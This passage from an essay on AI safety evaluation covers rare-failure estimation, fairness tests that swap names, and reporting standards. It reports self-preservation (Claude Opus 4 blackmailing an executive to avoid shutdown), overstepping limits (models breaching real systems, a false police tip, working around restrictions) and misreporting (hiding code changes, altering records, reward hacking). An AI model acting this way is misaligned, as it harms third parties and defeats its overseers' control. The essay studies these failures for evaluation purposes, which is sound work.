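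They also used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk on other prompts, with good results. But they split the rewritten requests at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the deployment set. This split is an easy case for any method that assumes the two sets are alike.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often several blends fail, and extrapolate to the original. They needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to identify the prompts that would eventually cause a failure. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, not whether its probabilities are accurate. They also argue that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect variation in harmfulness among a dataset's prompts more than variation in a model's answers. If so,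 the line could need to be refitted for a new set of prompts, even for the same model.

Importance sampling can also miss a hidden group. If the unsafe model rarely gives one kind of harmful answer that the original model does give, most estimates will be too low. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the unsafe model to make the target event more common without moving too far from the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but they used small models and mostly tested events chosen because their true probability could be checked, such as the appearance of particular words.

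A related problem is estimating how often random prompts trigger a specific output when the model always chooses its most likely next word. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. More elaborate methods can also return zero if their search finds no prompt that triggers the output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. A method that tended to overestimate performed best when underestimates carried a much larger penalty.

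All of these estimators need access to a model's internals or output probabilities, which outsiders often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It finds the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, the final group has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The paper uses this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and the estimates changed with the model that supplied the fragments. The paper therefore presents the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

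## Unrecorded conditions in evaluations of frontier models

A general-purpose chatbot can fail more often under conditions that its test data don't record, such as the user's dialect, the topic or the length of the conversation. For an agent, which can also take actions such as running code or filling in forms, the condition might be which tools it has or whether the rules allow it to finish the task. Some models may also behave differently when they treat a situation as a test.

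EvalTree and Competency Gaps can't find such a failure if the condition never varies in the benchmark. If no test prompt comes with a user's name, for example, no breakdown of the results will show whether names matter. Evaluators first have to label the condition or vary it themselves:

| Condition | How to label or vary it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's name | Give the system a name | People with different names also write differently |
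| Topic | Have a model classify each prompt | Some labels are wrong |
| Dialect | Guess it from the text, or rewrite the prompt | Wrong guesses, or rewrites that sound unnatural |
| Conversation length, available tools | Read them from the logs | Long conversations may also be harder |
| Whether the model treats the situation as a test | Read its reasoning, or change the evidence it sees | The stated reasoning may not explain the behaviour |

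### Swapping names in real conversations

ChatGPT can remember a user's name and use it in later conversations. In 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether the name changed OpenAI's models' answers:

1. Take the first message of a real conversation. Later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers, so the evaluator can't reuse them.
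2. Generate answers to this message for two names typical of one group and two typical of another. This gives four pairs of answers to compare.
3. Show GPT-4o the message and a pair of answers, but not the names. Ask whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and which way round.
4. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order, and average the results.
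5. Subtract the share of pairs that match the reverse of a stereotype from the share that match the stereotype.

The subtraction removes stereotypes that arise by chance. Suppose a model suggests engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time, regardless of the name. In a quarter of the pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, but in another quarter the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero. If the model instead suggests engineering to 60% of men and 40% of women, these shares become 36% and 16%. The net rate is then 20 points, the same as the difference between 60% and 40%.

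Hiding the names from GPT-4o also affected its judgments. When the researchers told it which group had received which answer, it marked nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often did the same after they swapped the groups.

Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers and used GPT-4o to help sort them into 66 tasks, such as "write a story". These tasks cover only about 30% of prompts, so they also took a random sample of all prompts. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

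On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each model. For stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, more than 20 times its average. The other five models' rates were below 1% on every task. In the four models that the researchers compared, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

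The results also depended on details that an evaluator might not think to vary. Rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that the user writes. This may be partly because the text around the profile described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests. For one request for project ideas, the answers differed by name when the user asked for "5" ideas but not when they asked for "some".

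Racial stereotypes were generally less common than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Answer quality, as rated by GPT-4o, showed no statistically significant differences by race or gender.

### How far people agreed with the grader

To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers had people rate answers to prompts from two public collections of conversations. For gender, they used 50 pairs of answers:

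| Judgement | Correlation with people's average rating | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–white stereotype | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotype | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–white stereotype | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable. Even for gender, the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample, where nearly every pair scores close to zero. The low rates for Hispanic names are much weaker evidence, because GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better, but one of those graders, Llama 3.1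 405B, reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names.

The researchers also searched for differences that nobody had listed. GPT-4o read seven prompts at a time, with the answers for both groups, and suggested differences that recurred. It then merged similar suggestions and checked each one on the full set of answers, and the researchers kept those that passed a Bonferroni correction. GPT-4o judged the answer for the woman's name simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where no difference would give 50%. With 100,000 prompts, a gap this small can be statistically significant, but people might not notice it, since they agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about which answers were simpler.

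### What a name swap can't measure

Swapping names avoids the labelling errors of proxies such as BISG, which guesses race from a surname and address. The evaluator chooses the names and so knows which answers belong to which. Both groups of answers respond to the same message, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain any gap between them.

However, the result is the effect of a name, which is only part of the difference between the groups' experiences. The full gap in failure rates between groups A and B has two parts:

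gap = (effect of the name on A's messages) + (effect of A's messages differing from B's)

Suppose a model fails on 15% of messages in a certain dialect and 5% of other messages, whatever the user's name. If group A writes 60% of its messages in the dialect and group B writes 10%, the model's failure rates are 11% for group A and 6% for group B. Swapping users' names would correctly show that the name has no effect, but it would not reveal the five-point gap between the groups.

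Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in writing style and topic. They cite a study that found GPT-4 was less accurate for users with limited English or less education. Their own tests covered only English prompts, two genders, four racial groups and names drawn largely from US data.

### Political wording and the security of code

The same approach works for any phrase that an evaluator can add to a prompt. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, applies it to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

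CrowdStrike ran each of 50 coding tasks five times with each of 121 wordings in the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which produced 30,250 answers. A language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. The wordings had nothing to do with the tasks, so an unbiased model should have produced equally secure code with all of them.

Without any added wording, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points.

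This comparison changes two things at once, and "industrial control system" might affect the code even without "Tibet". CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system alone, which would have been a better baseline.

Chance could also explain much of the increase. Each wording has 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also has 250 answers and the answers are independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 3% of the time when the wording has no effect. We would therefore expect three or four such gaps by chance in 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike's example was one of the more striking results, so the true rate is probably lower than 27.2%.

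CrowdStrike has stronger evidence for the political phrases in general. It reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Its list of phrases suggests that each of the three appeared in 12 wordings, which would mean 3,000 answers for each. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the combined rates, name the statistical test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons.

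The judge may also have contributed to the pattern. If political words influenced its scores, they could create a gap that isn't real. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable answers in a sample of 85 that a person also scored. The sample had fewer answers than there were wordings, so it can't show whether the judge's accuracy varied by wording.

The failure rate also depends on how an evaluation counts refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning the code in its reasoning. Suppose it refused 112 of 250 requests, and 35 of the 138 answers with code were vulnerable. The failure rate would be 25% of answers with code but 14% of all requests, which is below the baseline of 19%. An evaluation report needs to state which denominator it uses.

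CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have unintentionally linked these groups with negative behaviour in general. Another possibility is that any sensitive or unusual context distracts the model. CrowdStrike included some wordings that could help test this, such as "run by the Islamic State" and "in a highly sensitive environment", but doesn't report how often they led to insecure code.

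### Whether the model treats the situation as a test

Evaluators can't control how a model interprets a situation as directly as they can set a name. They can read what the model writes about the situation, or change the evidence it is given and see whether its behaviour changes.

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, used the first approach. The study placed models in fictional companies where they could commit blackmail or corporate espionage. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, then threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The highest rate of blackmail and similar misconduct that the newspaper reports is 96% of scenarios. Misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

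The study also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was being tested. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, in which case tests would understate the risk in real use.

But the split could look like this even if suspicion had no effect. Suppose a model decides on blackmail in 40 of 100 runs, for reasons unrelated to whether the scenario seems real. It then calls the scenario real in 36 of those 40 runs but in only 18 of the other 60, perhaps because it comments on the artificial set-up more often when it does not choose blackmail. The blackmail rate would be 67% in runs where it calls the scenario real (36 of 54) and 9% in the rest (4 of 46). A third factor could also affect both suspicion and blackmail. For example, a more detailed scenario might seem more real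 and offer better material for blackmail.

In September 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to distrust models' statements about whether they believe a situation is real. During cybersecurity exercises, four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had concluded that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

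The new conclusion came partly from an experiment similar to a name swap. Anthropic restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points within its original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards an interpretation that let it continue.

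Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. This is the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail study, so an evaluator can't assume that a model is safer when it mentions a test. Because the environment really was a simulation, the results don't show how often the newer models would take such actions in a real system.

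Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Splitting the results only by whether the model called the situation real would have missed this effect.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted way to succeed. The existing results had no examples of this slice, so no analysis of them could have found it. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

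Models that do better on the original blackmail tests may still fail in other ways. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and claims to have removed the behaviour from newer models. But Anthropic's later work on agentic misalignment describes other failures, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

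### Failures that a task score doesn't record

A model can finish its task and still do something harmful along the way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
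- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Some involved websites run by US government agencies.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

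A score based on whether the model completed a task on the page could count the model's tip to the police as a success. To find the failure, someone had to look at what the model had sent and where. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police hadn't noticed it because the website had marked it as spam.

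*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Evaluators could record whether a restriction blocked the task in each run, then measure how often the agent stopped, asked for help or broke the rule in the blocked runs. An average over all runs would mostly reflect tasks that no restriction blocked.

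Estimating a rate requires the total number of runs as well as the number of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives both for a separate incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing it on a cybersecurity challenge. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs are independent. The interval applies only to similar runs of this challenge, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

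For the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search rarely misses such incidents. Even if the four were a random sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. An earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts from runs with internet access.

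Agent logs can also supply the attributes for a breakdown. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups tests of a coding agent by features of its logs, such as how it moved between exploring, editing and testing code. The aim is to detect whether a new version has become worse at one kind of task even if its average has improved. *CASPER* looks for groups in which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed, so that a few tests can represent each group. Its groups had more consistent results than those from two clustering methods. Because the groups depend on the old version's results, however, a high failure rate in one of them needs checking on new tasks.

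Muse and colleagues describe a rule that rejects a new version if its score falls below a threshold in any group. If the threshold is the old version's score, chance alone will often trigger a rejection, so the rule should allow for sampling error and the number of groups.

### What an evaluation report should state

Developers often publish safety results in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. It also covers usage policy violations, computer use, coding and "reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For results like these, readers need more than an average to judge whether it could hide a failing group. The following invented example shows what they would need for an agent that handles customer requests:

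| Group | Source of label | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% (1.6–2.4%) |
| More than 20 messages | Logs | 400 | 24 | 6.0% (4.1–8.8%) |
| Limited English | Classifier's guess | 600 | 30 | 5.0% (3.5–7.0%) |
| Uses a screen reader | User's settings | 12 | 0 | 0% (0–24%) |

A report should state whether each label came from a record, a change the evaluator made, or a guess. The 5% for limited English is the rate among people whom the classifier assigned to that group, which may differ from the group's real rate. If the evaluator instead rewrote the same messages in limited English, the result would measure the effect of the rewriting. The report should also list conditions that never varied, such as the language or the set of tools, because the evaluation cannot show how they affect the results.

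The report should give the number of failures and the number of items, as well as each group's share of the test and of real use. Long conversations, for example, make up 8% of this test but could be more common in real use. For agents, the report should count independent tasks as well as runs, because five runs of one task provide less evidence than one run each of five different tasks. It should also explain how it counts refusals and runs that ended early.

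The interval for limited English covers only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. To correct for those mistakes, readers need to know how often the classifier is wrong among successes and among failures. If a language model also decides what counts as a failure, they need its error rates within each group.

Results for three groups mean something different if the evaluator chose those groups in advance than if they were the worst three of 200. The evaluator should report how many attributes, combinations and wordings they tried, including those that revealed no failures, and which results come from a separate holdout set.

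**Groups too small to assess.** The agent made no errors with screen reader users, but with only 12 conversations, its true failure rate could be above 20%. The report should call this result "inconclusive" rather than "no difference found". For groups absent from the test, it should give any limit that the overall failure rate places on the group's rate. It should also state the assumptions behind any forecast for rarer inputs.

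### Privacy and cost

Publishing these details can compromise privacy. The count for screen reader users could help someone identify one of the 12 people, especially if combined with their location or conversation topic. A report could instead say that the group had fewer than 20 conversations and was too small to assess, which tells readers most of what they need. Swapping names also helps protect privacy, because the evaluator doesn't have to record any real user's race or gender.

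Eloundou and colleagues removed personal information from the private conversations and had GPT-4o analyse them, so fewer people needed to read them. They used public conversations for the human ratings and the published examples. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the main results, and GPT-4o's agreement with human raters may differ on private conversations. The researchers published the instructions needed to run a similar test on other prompts.

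Another option is to give an independent reviewer access to data that the developer can't publish. For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer depend only on the developer's account. The same arrangement could work for details that create security risks, such as the names of the affected organisations, which Anthropic withheld from its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

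Many of the reporting requirements take little extra work, because the evaluator already has the counts, the source of each label and the list of groups searched. Larger samples and human labels take more. A test of one wording chosen in advance would need about 410 independent answers for that wording, and the same number for the baseline, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. With a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons, each wording and the baseline would need about 1,000 answers, for a total of about 121,000, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected.

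An evaluator with a smaller budget could test a few wordings thoroughly, or test many with a small sample each and collect new answers only for the worst. For example, a first stage with 100 answers for each of the 121 wordings and a second with 800 new answers for each of the ten worst and for the baseline would take 20,900 answers, about two-thirds as many as CrowdStrike used. The second stage would need a correction for only ten comparisons, but the first could miss a wording with a real but moderate effect.
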